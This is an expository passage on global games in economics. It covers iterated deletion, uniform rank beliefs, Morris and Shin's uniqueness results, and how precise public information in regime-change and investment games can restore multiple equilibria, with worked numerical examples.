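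The example from the 1998 model, with a cost of 0.4, a reward of 1 and errors of at most 0.05, illustrates how deletion relates to the derivative test. If everyone always attacked, the regime would fall at every θ up to 1, and a player would attack at signals up to 1.01. If the others attack at signals up to 1.01, the regime falls at θ up to about 0.964, and the player's best reply is to attack at signals up to about 0.974. If we start instead from nobody attacking, the first two cutoffs are 0.01 and about 0.065. From either side, each further round reduces the distance to the equilibrium cutoff of 0.61 by about 9%.

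That percentage comes from the same calculation as the derivative test. When the others raise their cutoff by 0.01, a player's best reply rises by only about 0.0091, so the two sequences converge to the same cutoff. If her best reply could rise by more than the others' cutoff did, the sequences might converge to different cutoffs.

Deletion takes more rounds when the errors are smaller. After the first cutoff of 1.01, it takes 39 more rounds to come within 0.01 of the equilibrium. With errors a tenth as large, it takes about 370. Few people would reason through so many steps, so deletion doesn't realistically describe how people reason.

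Players can also reach the same outcome by learning. Milgrom and Roberts consider players who adjust their strategies over time and eventually drop any that the others' recent behaviour could not justify. These include players who respond to what the others did last time, and more sophisticated learners. If the game has only one equilibrium, all such processes converge to it from any starting point.

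When a game has several equilibria, the one players reach can depend on where they start. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, studies this in games with complementarities, two actions and finitely many players. From any starting pattern of play, players first switch only from the high action to the low one, until nobody wants to, and then only from low to high. They end at the lowest equilibrium that any sequence of individual best replies can reach from that start. Reversing the two steps gives the highest. If the game has only one equilibrium, both orders lead to it.

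Heinemann and Illing proved the 1998 result by deletion and extended it to a broader class of probability distributions, and to speculators who are unsure how others will behave or react to sunspots. A sunspot is a publicly observed event that has no effect on payoffs but that people might use to coordinate. With two equilibria, speculators could attack after some sunspots and not after others. If only one action survives deletion at a given signal, a sunspot cannot change what a rational speculator does at that signal.

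### Finding the threshold without the rounds

We can find the limit of deletion without going through the rounds by working out what the marginal player believes about her rank among the other players. In the 1998 model with uniform errors, she considers every rank equally likely. This uniform rank belief holds for errors with any continuous distribution if all values of θ are equally likely in advance (a flat prior).

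Write each signal as x = θ + σe, where e is the player's own error, drawn from a distribution with cumulative function F. Another player has a lower signal than hers exactly when his error is lower. The share of players with lower signals is therefore F(e). She does not know e, and under a flat prior her signal tells her nothing about it, because a signal of 0.6 is just as likely to come from a state of 0.5 and an error of 0.1 as that error was to begin with. For any share z between 0 and 1,

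Pr(F(e) ≤ z) = Pr(e ≤ F⁻¹(z)) = z.

She thus thinks there is a 30% chance that fewer than 30% of the others have lower signals, and an 80% chance that fewer than 80% do. This is the uniform rank belief, and it does not require the errors to be symmetric or to average zero.

The reasoning is even simpler with a finite number of players. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that if n players draw their errors independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest error, the second lowest, and so on. A player who learns nothing about her error from her signal therefore assigns probability 1/n to each rank.

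As in the 1998 model, a marginal player with a uniform rank belief gives collapse a probability of one minus the critical mass at θ*. In the regime-change game, the critical mass there is θ* itself, so indifference requires

1 − θ* = c, so θ* = 1 − c.

The threshold is therefore the same for any distribution of the errors, but the cutoff signal depends on the distribution. For example, with a cost of 0.4 and normal errors of standard deviation 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.625. *Global Games I* (Oyama, 2023) gives the threshold as c because its θ measures the regime's weakness.

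The same method solves the investment game, whether it has two players or a large population. If l is the share of others who invest, the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + l. When l is uniform, its average is 0.5, so the expected payoff is zero at θ = 0.5.

Morris and Shin turn this into a rule in which each player estimates θ from her signal, supposes that the share of others taking each action is uniformly distributed, and chooses the better action. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The belief is correct only for the marginal player. In the investment game, a player with a signal of 0.8 and small errors can be almost sure that everyone else will invest, so investing is worth about 0.8 to her. Under the rule, she values it at 0.3. Both numbers are positive, so she invests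 either way. The rule always gives the equilibrium action here, and it takes one step instead of hundreds.

### Morris and Shin's general result

Proposition 2.1 in Morris and Shin's survey extends the argument to a class of games with a large population and two actions, 0 and 1. The function π(l, x) is a player's gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 when a share l of the others choose action 1 and her signal is x. High signals favour action 1, as in the investment game. The proposition rests on five assumptions.

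| Assumption | What it requires | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A1, action monotonicity | π never falls as l rises | Provides the strategic complementarity that lets threshold strategies set limits for all others |
| A2, state monotonicity | π never falls as x rises | Makes the best reply to a threshold strategy another threshold strategy |
| A3, strict Laplacian state monotonicity | The average of π over all l from 0 to 1 is zero at only one state, θ* | Leaves only one cutoff at which the marginal player is indifferent |
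| A4, limit dominance | Action 0 is best at very low signals and action 1 at very high ones, whatever the others do | Gives deletion a starting point at each end |
| A5, continuity | The expected gain changes continuously with the signal and with beliefs about l | Ensures that a player is indifferent at each of the two limits |

A3 serves the same purpose as the derivative test. Under a flat prior, the marginal player's expected gain at a common cutoff k is the average of π(l, k) over all l, because her beliefs about l are uniform. A3 requires this average to be zero at only one value of k. A5 does not require π to be continuous, so it allows a jump in payoffs like the one in the regime-change game.

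Proposition 2.1 also assumes a flat prior and payoffs that depend on the player's own signal rather than on θ. Under these conditions, for any σ above zero, the only strategy that survives deletion is to choose action 0 when the signal is below θ* and action 1 when it is above. Morris and Shin call this strategy "essentially" unique because a player whose signal is exactly θ* may choose either action. The proof follows the same steps as in the investment game. Deletion from each end leads to a limit at which the marginal player is indifferent, and by A3 both limits must equal θ*.

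In most applications, people do have prior information, and payoffs depend on the true state. Proposition 2.2 covers these cases, but only when the errors are small. The prior can have any continuously differentiable density that is positive everywhere on the real line. The errors must have a finite mean, and in the dominance regions the advantage of the better action must stay above some fixed positive amount. Then, for any distance δ > 0, if the errors are small enough, every surviving strategy chooses action 0 at signals up to θ* − δ and action 1 at signals from θ* + δ upwards.

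This conclusion is weaker than that of Proposition 2.1. It does not determine what players do within δ of θ*, or how small the errors must be for a given prior. The proof works because a player with a very precise signal considers only a narrow range of states possible, and the prior density hardly varies over that range. Her beliefs about her rank are then close to uniform.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003), prove limit uniqueness for games with any number of players and actions. A single strategy for each player again survives as the errors vanish, but in some games which strategy survives depends on how the errors are distributed.

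### Which outcome is selected, and is it a good one?

Van Damme and Carlsson showed that in two-player games with two actions, the surviving outcome is the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called risk dominant. Each player would lose something by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the product of the two players' losses is larger. In the investment game, a player who departs from joint investment loses θ, and one who departs from joint inaction loses 1 − θ. Investing is therefore risk dominant if θ² is greater than (1 − θ)², that is, if θ is above 0.5. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the best reply to a belief that the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

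With more than two players, global games and Harsanyi and Selten's method generally select different equilibria. Suppose that three hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, that each share is worth 1, and that hunting hares brings a safe payoff of s. In van Damme and Carlsson's version, each hunter has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of s. The marginal hunter thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will join the stag hunt, so he gives success a probability of one third. The hunters therefore go after the stag if s is below about 0.333. In Harsanyi and Selten's method, each hunter starts by believing that each of the others will join independently with probability 1 − s. Success then has a probability of (1 − s)², which is greater than s when s is below about 0.382. If s is 0.35, their method selects the stag hunt, while the global game selects hares.

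Van Damme and Carlsson trace such disagreements to different assumptions about how correlated the other players' beliefs and actions are. They see an advantage in their own approach because it derives the players' uncertainty from a fully specified game, while the earlier theories assume it.

The selected outcome can be bad for everyone. In the investment game, both players gain from joint investment whenever θ is above 0, but with very small errors they invest only if θ is above 0.5. When θ is 0.4, each player earns nothing but could have earned 0.4. The loss can be larger in bigger groups. If all ten hunters are needed to catch the stag, the marginal hunter assigns success a probability of only one tenth, so the hunters give up a stag worth 1 to each of them for hares worth 0.11.

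In the regime-change game, each attacker misses a gain of 1 − c when θ is between 1 − c and 1, though people who depend on the regime may prefer that outcome.

Players might do better if they could talk before they choose. Morris and Shin discuss a version of the two-player game in which each player also receives a small amount δ if the other invests, whatever she does. The extra amount does not change anyone's best reply. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players truthfully announce their signals and then invest whenever it is efficient. If δ is positive, each player has a reason to exaggerate her signal, because she wants the other to invest even when she plans to stay out. Truthful announcements can then no longer lead to the efficient outcome, although less informative ones may still be better than no communication.

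## What does the derivative test check when there is public information?

The uniform rank belief depends on a flat prior. In a real crisis, players usually know something about θ before they see their private signals, because speculators read the same official statistics and depositors read the same newspapers. With this shared information, the marginal player no longer thinks every rank is equally likely. If her signal is higher than the public information suggested, she suspects that her error was positive and that most other players therefore have lower signals.

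Suppose the public information puts θ at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a player's signal is 0.7. She expects about 62% of the others to have lower signals, compared with 50% under a flat prior. If everyone attacks when their signal is below 0.7, those 62% attack. A high cutoff therefore gives the marginal player more reason to attack than it would under a flat prior, and a low cutoff gives her less. If this effect is strong enough, a high cutoff and a low one can both be equilibria, and the derivative test shows how strong it has to be.

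### From two conditions to one equation

Suppose that before the private signals arrive, θ has a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1/α, and that each private signal equals θ plus an independent normal error with variance 1/β. The number y can be the mean of a prior that everyone shares or a public signal, such as the statistics that a central bank publishes in Metz (2003), *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*. The players' beliefs are the same either way.

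When everyone attacks at signals up to x*, the share attacking in state θ is Φ(√β(x* − θ)). The critical-mass condition requires this share to be just enough at the regime threshold:

Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*, so x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β.

A player with signal x combines it with the public information. Her estimate of θ is the weighted average (αy + βx)/(α + β), and its precision is α + β. The indifference condition requires the marginal player to give collapse a probability of c:

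Φ(√(α + β) [θ* − (αy + βx*)/(α + β)]) = c.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by √(α + β) gives

(α + β)θ* − αy − βx* = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c).

Now substitute the expression for x* from the critical-mass condition. The terms in βθ* cancel, which leaves one equation in θ*:

α(θ* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c).

Each solution is a threshold equilibrium. The right side is constant in θ*, so the number of equilibria is the number of times the left side equals it as θ* goes from 0 to 1.

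The equation for the threshold θ* has at least one solution. As θ* approaches 0, Φ⁻¹(θ*) goes to minus infinity and the left side of the equation goes to plus infinity. As θ* approaches 1, the left side goes to minus infinity. Because the left side is continuous, it takes every value in between, so it must equal the right side at least once. These extremes correspond to the dominance regions. For example, a threshold near 0 goes with a cutoff so low that the marginal player is practically sure the regime will fall by itself.

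### The slope and the bound

The slope of the left side is

α − √β/φ(Φ⁻¹(θ*)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The density is never higher than 1/√(2π), a value it reaches at zero, which here means θ* = 1/2. The slope is therefore greatest at θ* = 1/2, where it equals α − √(2πβ). It is never positive if and only if

α/√β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51.

If the two sides of this condition are equal, the slope is zero only at θ* = 1/2 and negative everywhere else, so there is still only one solution.

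In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2004) state the condition in terms of standard deviations. The private signal's standard deviation must be at most √(2π) times the square of the public signal's. If the private standard deviation is 0.1 (β = 100), α can be at most 25.07, so the public standard deviation must be at least about 0.20. If the private standard deviation is 0.01, the public one can be as low as 0.063.

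The bound does not depend on y or c, because changing them only moves the two sides of the equation up or down. When the bound fails, the left side rises over an interval around θ* = 1/2. Then y and c matter, because the equation has one solution or several depending on where the fixed value lies. The bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness at a particular y, as Metz says. This is compatible with Angeletos and Werning's "if and only if", which is correct for uniqueness at every y.

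For β = 100 and y = 0.5, the table gives the probability that the marginal player assigns to collapse. The cutoff that produces a given threshold does not depend on α, because the size of the attack depends only on the private signals.

| Common cutoff | Regime threshold it produces | Probability with α = 0 | With α = 10 | With α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.116 | 0.2 | 80% | 70% | 59% |
| 0.375 | 0.4 | 60% | 56% | 52% |
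| 0.500 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.625 | 0.6 | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| 0.884 | 0.8 | 20% | 30% | 41% |

In all three cases the probability falls as the cutoff rises, so it equals the cost at only one cutoff. But it falls more slowly when the public information is more precise. At a cost of 0.4, the threshold is 0.60 with no public information, 0.67 when α is 10 and 0.82 when α is 20. When α is above 25.07, the probability rises with the cutoff over part of the range.

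### More attackers against better news

As in the 1998 model, a higher common cutoff raises both the regime threshold and the marginal player's estimate of θ. The precision of her estimate stays at α + β, so the probability she assigns to collapse depends only on the gap between the threshold and her estimate. The derivative test checks which of the two rises faster as the cutoff increases.

Differentiating the critical-mass condition shows that the threshold rises by √β·φ/(1 + √β·φ) for each unit increase in the cutoff, where φ is short for φ(Φ⁻¹(θ*)). Her estimate rises by β/(α + β). With a flat prior, α is zero and her estimate rises by the full unit. The threshold always rises by less than one unit, so the test never fails in this case. With public information, she gives some weight to y, which has not changed, so her estimate rises by less than her signal does.

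For example, let β be 100 and θ* be 0.5. Raising the cutoff by 0.01 raises the threshold by 0.0080. The same change raises her estimate by 0.0091 if α is 10 and by 0.0083 if α is 20. If α is 25.07, her estimate also rises by 0.0080, and the two effects cancel.

Dividing the first rate by the second gives the slope of the best reply. If the others raise their cutoff slightly, the threshold rises, and a player who was indifferent must raise her own cutoff until her estimate has risen by the same amount. Her best-reply cutoff therefore has a slope of

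[√βφ/(1 + √βφ)] × (α + β)/β.

The slope is at most 1 exactly when αφ is at most √β, which is the same condition as the derivative test. In the example, the slope is 0.88 when α is 10 and 0.96 when α is 20. If two different cutoffs were both best replies to themselves, the average slope of the best reply between them would be 1, which is impossible if the slope is always below 1.

It may seem odd that the bound compares α with the square root of β, and not with β itself. Suppose everyone comes to expect a threshold that is higher by a small amount Δ. For a player to go on giving collapse a probability of c, her estimate must rise by Δ, and for that her signal must rise by (1 + α/β)Δ. The cutoff therefore moves up by (α/β)Δ more than the threshold does. At the new threshold, the extra attackers are the players whose signals fall in this additional strip. Signals have a density of at most √β/√(2π),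 so the strip contains at most

(α/β)Δ × √β/√(2π) = (α/√β)Δ/√(2π)

of the population. But a regime that is stronger by Δ takes Δ more attackers to bring down. If α/√β is below √(2π), too few join, and the higher threshold can't sustain itself.

When private signals are more precise, players give less weight to the public information, which narrows the strip. But their signals also lie closer together, so a strip of any given width contains more of them. The strip's width is proportional to 1/β and the density of signals to √β, so the narrowing has the stronger effect.

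Guimarães and Morris (2005), in *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions*, base a more general proof on the same idea. They show that when the threshold players expect rises, the threshold that results from their best replies rises by less. In their model, players can differ in the precision of their signals, and the bound depends on the average standard deviation of their errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. If half the players have errors of 0.05 and half of 0.15, the bound is the same as if everyone had errors of 0.1. The bound also depends on how much stronger a regime each extra attacker can bring down. If an attack by one more percent of the population raises the threshold by 0.02 instead of 0.01, private errors must be half as large to guarantee uniqueness. The condition is exact in the simple regime-change game but only sufficient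 when groups differ.

Metz presents the test graphically, plotting the cutoff signal against the threshold state with one curve for each equilibrium condition. The indifference condition is a straight line with slope 1 + α/β. The critical-mass condition is a curve with slope 1 + 1/(√βφ), which is at least 1 + √(2π/β). If the curve is steeper than the line everywhere, they can cross only once, and comparing the line's slope with the curve's minimum slope gives the same bound.

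### The other conditions in the proof

Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, proves uniqueness for a related two-player game by checking how a player's expected payoff changes in three cases: when only the other player's cutoff moves, when only the player's own signal moves, and when the two are equal and move together. The derivative test is the third check. The first check establishes strategic complementarity, which the regime-change game always has.

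The check on a player's own signal is easy to overlook. A solution of the equation guarantees only that the marginal player is indifferent, so a proof must still show, as in the 1998 model, that players on either side of the cutoff want to follow it. Holding the others' cutoff fixed, a player with signal x gives collapse the probability

Φ(√(α + β) [θ* − (αy + βx)/(α + β)]).

This falls as x rises for any α and β, because a higher signal raises her estimate without changing the estimate's precision. Every solution of the equation is therefore an equilibrium, including the extra ones that appear when the derivative test fails.

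Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, give an example where this step needs its own proof. They add a large investor who wants the peg to survive and can secretly pay to defend it. He does so only when his private signal is intermediate, because at lower signals he expects the defence to fail and at higher ones he thinks it unnecessary. A trader with a somewhat higher signal then infers that the economy is stronger, but she may also infer that a defence is less likely. The probability she assigns to a successful attack need not fall as her signal rises, so a cutoff at which she is indifferent might not be a best reply. Lukyanov and Yosifov derive two further inequalities that are enough to restore the usual pattern.

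Angeletos and Werning use iterated deletion to rule out strategies without a single cutoff, as do Guimarães and Morris. The method works here as it does with a flat prior.

### When payoffs depend directly on the state

In their survey, Morris and Shin work out the test for the investment game, where the payoff from investing, θ − 1 + l, changes smoothly with θ and with the share l of the others who invest. High signals favour investing, so the test now requires the marginal player's payoff to rise with the cutoff.

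It is convenient to state the cutoff in terms of a player's estimate of θ after she has combined her two kinds of information. Suppose everyone invests when this estimate is above κ. Another player's estimate is above κ if his private signal is above

κ + (α/β)(κ − y).

The marginal player, whose own estimate is κ, thinks that his signal has mean κ and variance 1/(α + β) + 1/β. The first part of the variance is her uncertainty about θ, and the second is his error. She therefore expects a share Φ(√γ(κ − y)) of the others to stay out, where

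γ = (α²/β) × (α + β)/(α + 2β),

and her payoff from investing is

v*(κ) = κ − Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

Its slope is 1 − √γ φ(√γ(κ − y)). The 1 is the direct gain from a higher estimate of θ, and the second term is the loss from fewer others investing. Since φ is at most 1/√(2π), the slope is never negative if and only if γ ≤ 2π, or about 6.28. In that case, there is only one equilibrium for any y.

Morris and Shin plot v*, the marginal player's payoff, for several values of γ, with y at 0.5. When γ is 0.1, the marginal player always expects about half of the others to invest, so her payoff is close to κ − 1/2. It rises from about −0.09 at an estimate of 0.4 to 0.09 at 0.6. When γ is 1000, a marginal player with an estimate of 0.4 is almost sure that the others will invest, because the public information is better than her estimate, so even a player with a private signal somewhat below 0.4 can have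 an estimate above the cutoff. Her payoff is about 0.40. At an estimate of 0.6, the public information is worse than her estimate, so she expects nearly everyone to stay out, and her payoff is about −0.40.

The bounds for the two games differ because γ is α²/β multiplied by (α + β)/(α + 2β), which is less than 1. This factor is close to 1 when private signals are very imprecise compared with public information, and close to 1/2 when they are very precise. The investment game can therefore have a unique equilibrium with α²/β almost as high as 4π, while the limit in the regime-change game is always 2π. With private errors of 0.1, α can be up to 33.2 in the investment game and only 25.07 in the regime-change game.

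In both games, the test depends on how many other players have signals close to the cutoff. In the regime-change game, it uses the size of the attack in a single state, θ*, and in any one state the signals have variance 1/β. In the investment game, each additional investor raises the payoff from investing in every state, so the marginal player averages over all the states she considers possible. From her point of view, another player's signal has the larger variance 1/β + 1/(α + β). Because the signals are more spread out, she expects fewer players to change their action when the cutoff moves. The factor in γ is the ratio of these two variances.

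Morris and Shin also give a condition for other smooth payoffs. Suppose that π(l, θ), the gain from choosing action 1 over action 0, never rises faster than K as l increases, and never more slowly than ε as θ increases. (Here ε is a lower bound on a slope, not the size of an error.) There is then a unique equilibrium if

α²/β < 2π(ε/K)².

K measures how much players care about one another's actions, and ε measures how much they care about the state. If K is twice ε, the limit on α²/β falls from 2π to a quarter of that, about 1.57. If the errors in private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, β is 100, so α must be below about 12.5.

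This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the investment game K and ε are both 1, so the condition requires α²/β to be below 2π, but uniqueness holds somewhat beyond that. The proof requires the effect of θ to outweigh the effect of l in every state, although outweighing it on average would be enough. The condition does not cover the regime-change game. There the payoff jumps when the attack reaches the critical size, so no finite K exists, and elsewhere the payoff does not change with θ, so ε would be zero. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, note that for more general payoffs a gap remains between the known necessary conditions and the known sufficient ones.

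### How strongly the equilibrium reacts to public news

When a game passes the test, the size of the slope still matters. Differentiating the equation for θ* with respect to y shows that each unit of better public news changes the regime threshold by

−(α/√β)φ / [1 − (α/√β)φ].

If the game passes the test, the denominator is positive, so good news lowers the threshold. The closer the game is to failing the test, the smaller the denominator can be, and the more the same news can move the threshold. Suppose private errors are 0.1 and the cost is 0.5, so that the threshold is 0.5 when y is 0.5. Raising y to 0.51 lowers the threshold by 0.007 if α is 10, by 0.04 if α is 20, and by about 0.15 if α is 24. A small change in public news can therefore determine whether many regimes survive, even when α is well below the level at which a second equilibrium becomes possible.

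The same denominator appears in Metz's calculation of how the cost of attacking affects the threshold. Her conclusion that a higher cost makes a crisis less likely therefore depends on the uniqueness condition. She also finds that when economic fundamentals are good, more precise public information makes a crisis less likely and more precise private information makes it more likely. When fundamentals are bad, both effects reverse.

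In the investment game, Morris and Shin measure the influence of public news by how far a player's private signal must fall to offset a rise in the public signal and leave her indifferent. They divide this by the fall needed if she cared only about θ and not about the other players, and call the ratio the publicity multiplier. With private errors of 0.1 and y at 0.5, it is about 5.5 when α is 10, 9.6 when α is 20 and 40 when α is 30. The public signal has this extra influence because she also learns from it what the others have seen. Morris and Shin suggest that this may be why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news. The reaction would then be rational, but the evidence they cite is mostly anecdotal.

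### Where the condition came from

Van Damme and Carlsson had already worked out explicit conditions for uniqueness with normal distributions in an appendix to their 1993 paper on equilibrium selection. According to Ui, each player's payoff in that version includes a random component common to everyone and another that is hers alone. Her signal is then her own payoff, which she knows exactly, rather than an estimate of a state that affects everyone. Economists call this a game with private values, while the regime-change game has common values.

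The variance that guarantees uniqueness depends on whether values are private or common. With private values, a higher signal raises a player's own payoff by the full amount, while with common values she discounts it because part of it may be error. Ui compares the two cases in a game where both players earn 2 if they coordinate on one action, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. If the players' signals have a correlation of 0.5, a variance above 0.24 guarantees uniqueness with private values, and one above 0.95 does so with common values. If the correlation is 0.1, the figures are 0.59 and 58.6. Unlike large private errors, large private differences in payoffs can thus produce uniqueness by themselves.

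Fukao (1994), in *Coordination Failures under Incomplete Information and Global Games*, came close to the linear version above. He models a new technology that is more useful when more people adopt it. Payoffs are linear, the common shock and the errors are normal, and the equilibrium is unique for certain pairs of standard deviations.

The regime-change model with its bound on α and β first appeared in *Coordination Risk and the Price of Debt*, a working paper by Morris and Shin (1999) that they published in 2004. The players are creditors of a distressed borrower, who may call in their loans early for fear that the others will do so first. Metz credits Morris and Shin with the condition and applies it to currency attacks in a paper she released as a research note in 2000 and published in a journal in 2002. In *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in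 coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) found that as both kinds of signal become more and more precise, the outcome depends on how fast the public error shrinks relative to the private one.

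## How many equilibria appear when the test fails?

When α/√β is above √(2π), the left side of the equation for θ* falls, rises and falls again as θ* goes from 0 to 1. The regime-change game then has up to three threshold equilibria, depending on the public mean y and the cost c.

### An example with three thresholds

Let α = 5, β = 1 and c = 0.5. The ratio α/√β is 5, about twice the bound. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, the equation becomes

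5(θ* − y) = Φ⁻¹(θ*).

If y is 0.5, there are three solutions.

| Regime threshold | Cutoff signal | Probability of collapse, given only the public information | Share of others the marginal player expects to have lower signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | −2.46 | 14% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.993 | 3.46 | 86% | 99% |

Solving the equation for y gives y = θ* − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/5, which shows how many thresholds there are at other values of y. As θ* goes from 0 to 1, the right side falls to 0.355, rises to 0.645 and then falls again. There are three thresholds if y lies between 0.355 and 0.645, two at exactly those values, and one everywhere else. When y is 0.6, for example, the thresholds are about 0.001, 0.71 and 0.97. When y is 0.7, only the lowest remains, at about 0.0002, and when y is 0.3, only the highest, at about 0.9998.

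If α is 2 instead of 5, the ratio is below the bound. The right side, now θ* − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/2, decreases throughout as θ* rises, so each y has exactly one threshold. As y rises from 0.355 to 0.645, the threshold falls smoothly from 0.83 to 0.17.

Failing the test therefore does not show that there are several equilibria. Angeletos and Werning prove that when the bound fails, there are several thresholds only if the public signal lies inside a certain interval. In their survey, Morris and Shin likewise write that there are several equilibria "for some values of y". Their 2005 note on public signals omits this qualification.

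The interval is narrow when the bound only just fails. With a cost of 0.5, it is as follows.

| α/√β | Values of y with three thresholds |
|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | None |
| 2.6 | 0.497 to 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| 5 | 0.355 to 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.214 to 0.786 |
| 50 | 0.056 to 0.944 |

Changing the cost shifts the interval without changing its width. With α = 5 and β = 1, lowering the cost to 0.4 moves the interval so that it runs from 0.479 to 0.769, and a game with y = 0.4 then has one equilibrium instead of three.

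Vives (2011), in *Strategic Complementarity, Fragility, and Regulation*, makes a similar point using the slope of the best reply. Several equilibria can exist only if this slope is above 1 somewhere, and they must exist if it is above 1 at an equilibrium. In the example, the slope reaches 1.71 at the cutoff that produces a threshold of 0.5. When y is 0.7, that cutoff is not an equilibrium. The slope is close to zero at the only equilibrium, so players' actions are strongly linked only at cutoffs they would not use.

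### Which of the three would players reach?

Suppose that y is 0.5 and that players repeat the game with a new θ each round, choosing the best reply to the cutoff the others used in the previous round. If everyone starts at the middle cutoff of 0.5, they stay there. If they start at 0.6, the cutoff rises to 0.67, 0.79, 1.00, 1.34, 1.87 and 2.58 in the following rounds and converges to 3.46. If they start at 0.4, it falls in the same way to −2.46. The middle equilibrium is unstable because the slope of the best reply there is 1.71, so each round enlarges any deviation. At the outer two equilibria the slope is only 0.11, so deviations shrink quickly.

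In the middle equilibrium, better news about the regime would also make more regimes fall. Raising y from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the middle threshold by 0.02, while it lowers each of the outer thresholds by about 0.001. Vives and Vravosinos cite a general result by Federico Echenique that, in games with strategic complementarities, equilibria that move continuously in the wrong direction are unstable. This is a reason not to base predictions on the middle equilibrium.

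The outer two equilibria are also the largest and smallest strategies that survive iterated deletion, since Milgrom and Roberts's theorem implies that those strategies are threshold equilibria here. If everyone always attacked, the best reply would be a cutoff of 3.5, which further rounds lower to 3.46. If nobody attacked, the best reply would be a cutoff of −2.5, which further rounds raise to −2.46. For signals between −2.46 and 3.46, deletion removes neither action. When y is 0.5, more than 99% of players are expected to receive signals in this range, so deletion determines the action of almost no players.

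If players adjust step by step, which outer equilibrium they reach depends on their history. Suppose y starts at 0.7, where almost nobody attacks, and slowly falls. Players stay near the lowest equilibrium until y passes 0.355, where that equilibrium disappears. Their cutoff then climbs to the highest equilibrium, and the regime threshold jumps from about 0.12 to more than 0.999. If y then rises again, they stay near the highest equilibrium until y passes 0.645. Vives describes a similar jump in a model of bank runs, where a sudden rise in the losses from selling assets early can move creditors from a low threshold to a high one.

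### How precise public news brings the equilibria back

In the example, each player's estimate of θ puts a weight of five sixths on the public information and one sixth on her own signal. When y is 0.5, she knows that most other players' estimates are also fairly close to 0.5, whatever their signals. Her signal has little influence on her estimate, but she can learn a good deal about her rank from it.

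A player with a signal of 3.46 estimates θ at only 0.993, so she concludes that her error was about 2.5 and that about 99% of the others have lower signals. If they all attack at signals up to 3.46, she can expect an attack large enough to give a regime of strength 0.993 an even chance of falling. A player with a signal of −2.46 reasons in the opposite direction and expects almost no attack. With a uniform rank belief, both players would expect half the others to have lower signals, and neither signal could be an equilibrium cutoff.

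At the middle cutoff, the marginal player expects half the others to have lower signals, but her rank belief is not uniform. She puts an 80% probability on the share being between 30% and 70%, while a uniform belief would put 40% on that range.

More precise private signals have the opposite effect. Angeletos and Werning describe private information as an anchor for individual behaviour, because when each player relies more on her own signal, the others find it harder to predict her action and so to coordinate on more than one outcome.

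### What happens as the signals become exact?

If only the private errors shrink, α/√β goes to zero and a single threshold remains. With α = 5, c = 0.5 and y = 0.6, there are three thresholds when β = 1 but only one, at 0.11, when β = 4. That threshold rises to 0.475 when β = 100 and to 0.498 when β = 10,000. Its limit is 1 − c, here 0.5, whatever the value of y. But the set of equilibria changes abruptly when the private errors are exactly zero, because θ is then common knowledge and both outcomes are again equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1.

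As private signals become more precise, the threshold can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, on its way to 1 − c, as Szkup (2014) shows in *Information Structure and Comparative Statics in Simple Global Games*. With α = 2, c = 0.4 and y = 0.65, for example, it falls from 0.716 when β is 1 to 0.595 when β is 16, then rises back towards 0.6. Szkup finds the same for the precision of the prior, and warns that a small improvement in information can do harm where a large one would help.

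If only the public error shrinks, α/√β grows without limit and several equilibria appear. With β = 1, c = 0.5, y = 0.5 and α = 10, the outer thresholds are within a millionth of 0 and 1. As α rises further, the interval of y with three thresholds widens towards the full range from 0 to 1. Morris and Shin note that in the investment game, once the public signal is precise enough, both actions survive deletion whenever y and the player's own estimate lie between 0 and 1.

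When both errors shrink, the outcome depends on α²/β, the square of the ratio α/√β. With α = 2 and β = 1, the ratio is 2 and there is always one threshold. If both kinds of information become ten times as precise, the ratio rises to 6.3 and several equilibria become possible. To keep the ratio at 2 when α rises tenfold, β must rise a hundredfold.

Hellwig states this as a condition on rates. As the signals become more precise, the equilibria converge to those of the common-knowledge game whenever the public signal's variance goes to zero at more than half the rate of the private signal's variance. Half the rate means that if the private variance falls by a factor of 10,000, the public variance falls by a factor of 100.

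For a cost of 0.5, the equation for θ* gives the limits below. They can be stated in terms of θ itself because y is almost always very close to θ when α is large.

| As both errors vanish, α²/β | Regimes for which both outcomes are possible |
|---|---|
| Stays at or below 2π | None: the regime falls if θ is below 0.5 and stands if it is above |
| Settles at 25 | θ between 0.355 and 0.645 |
| Grows without limit | θ between 0 and 1, as under common knowledge |

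Hellwig connects the condition to players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. An event is common p-belief, a weaker version of common knowledge, if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Hellwig shows that the same condition on rates determines whether common p-belief converges to common knowledge as the errors vanish.

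*Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, an early draft by Hellwig (2000), presents the result as an objection to Morris and Shin's 1998 paper. Hellwig argues that if we regard common knowledge as the limit of games with imperfect information, multiple equilibria survive as long as there is some valuable public information. The 1998 conclusion then applies to one of several ways of approaching common knowledge.

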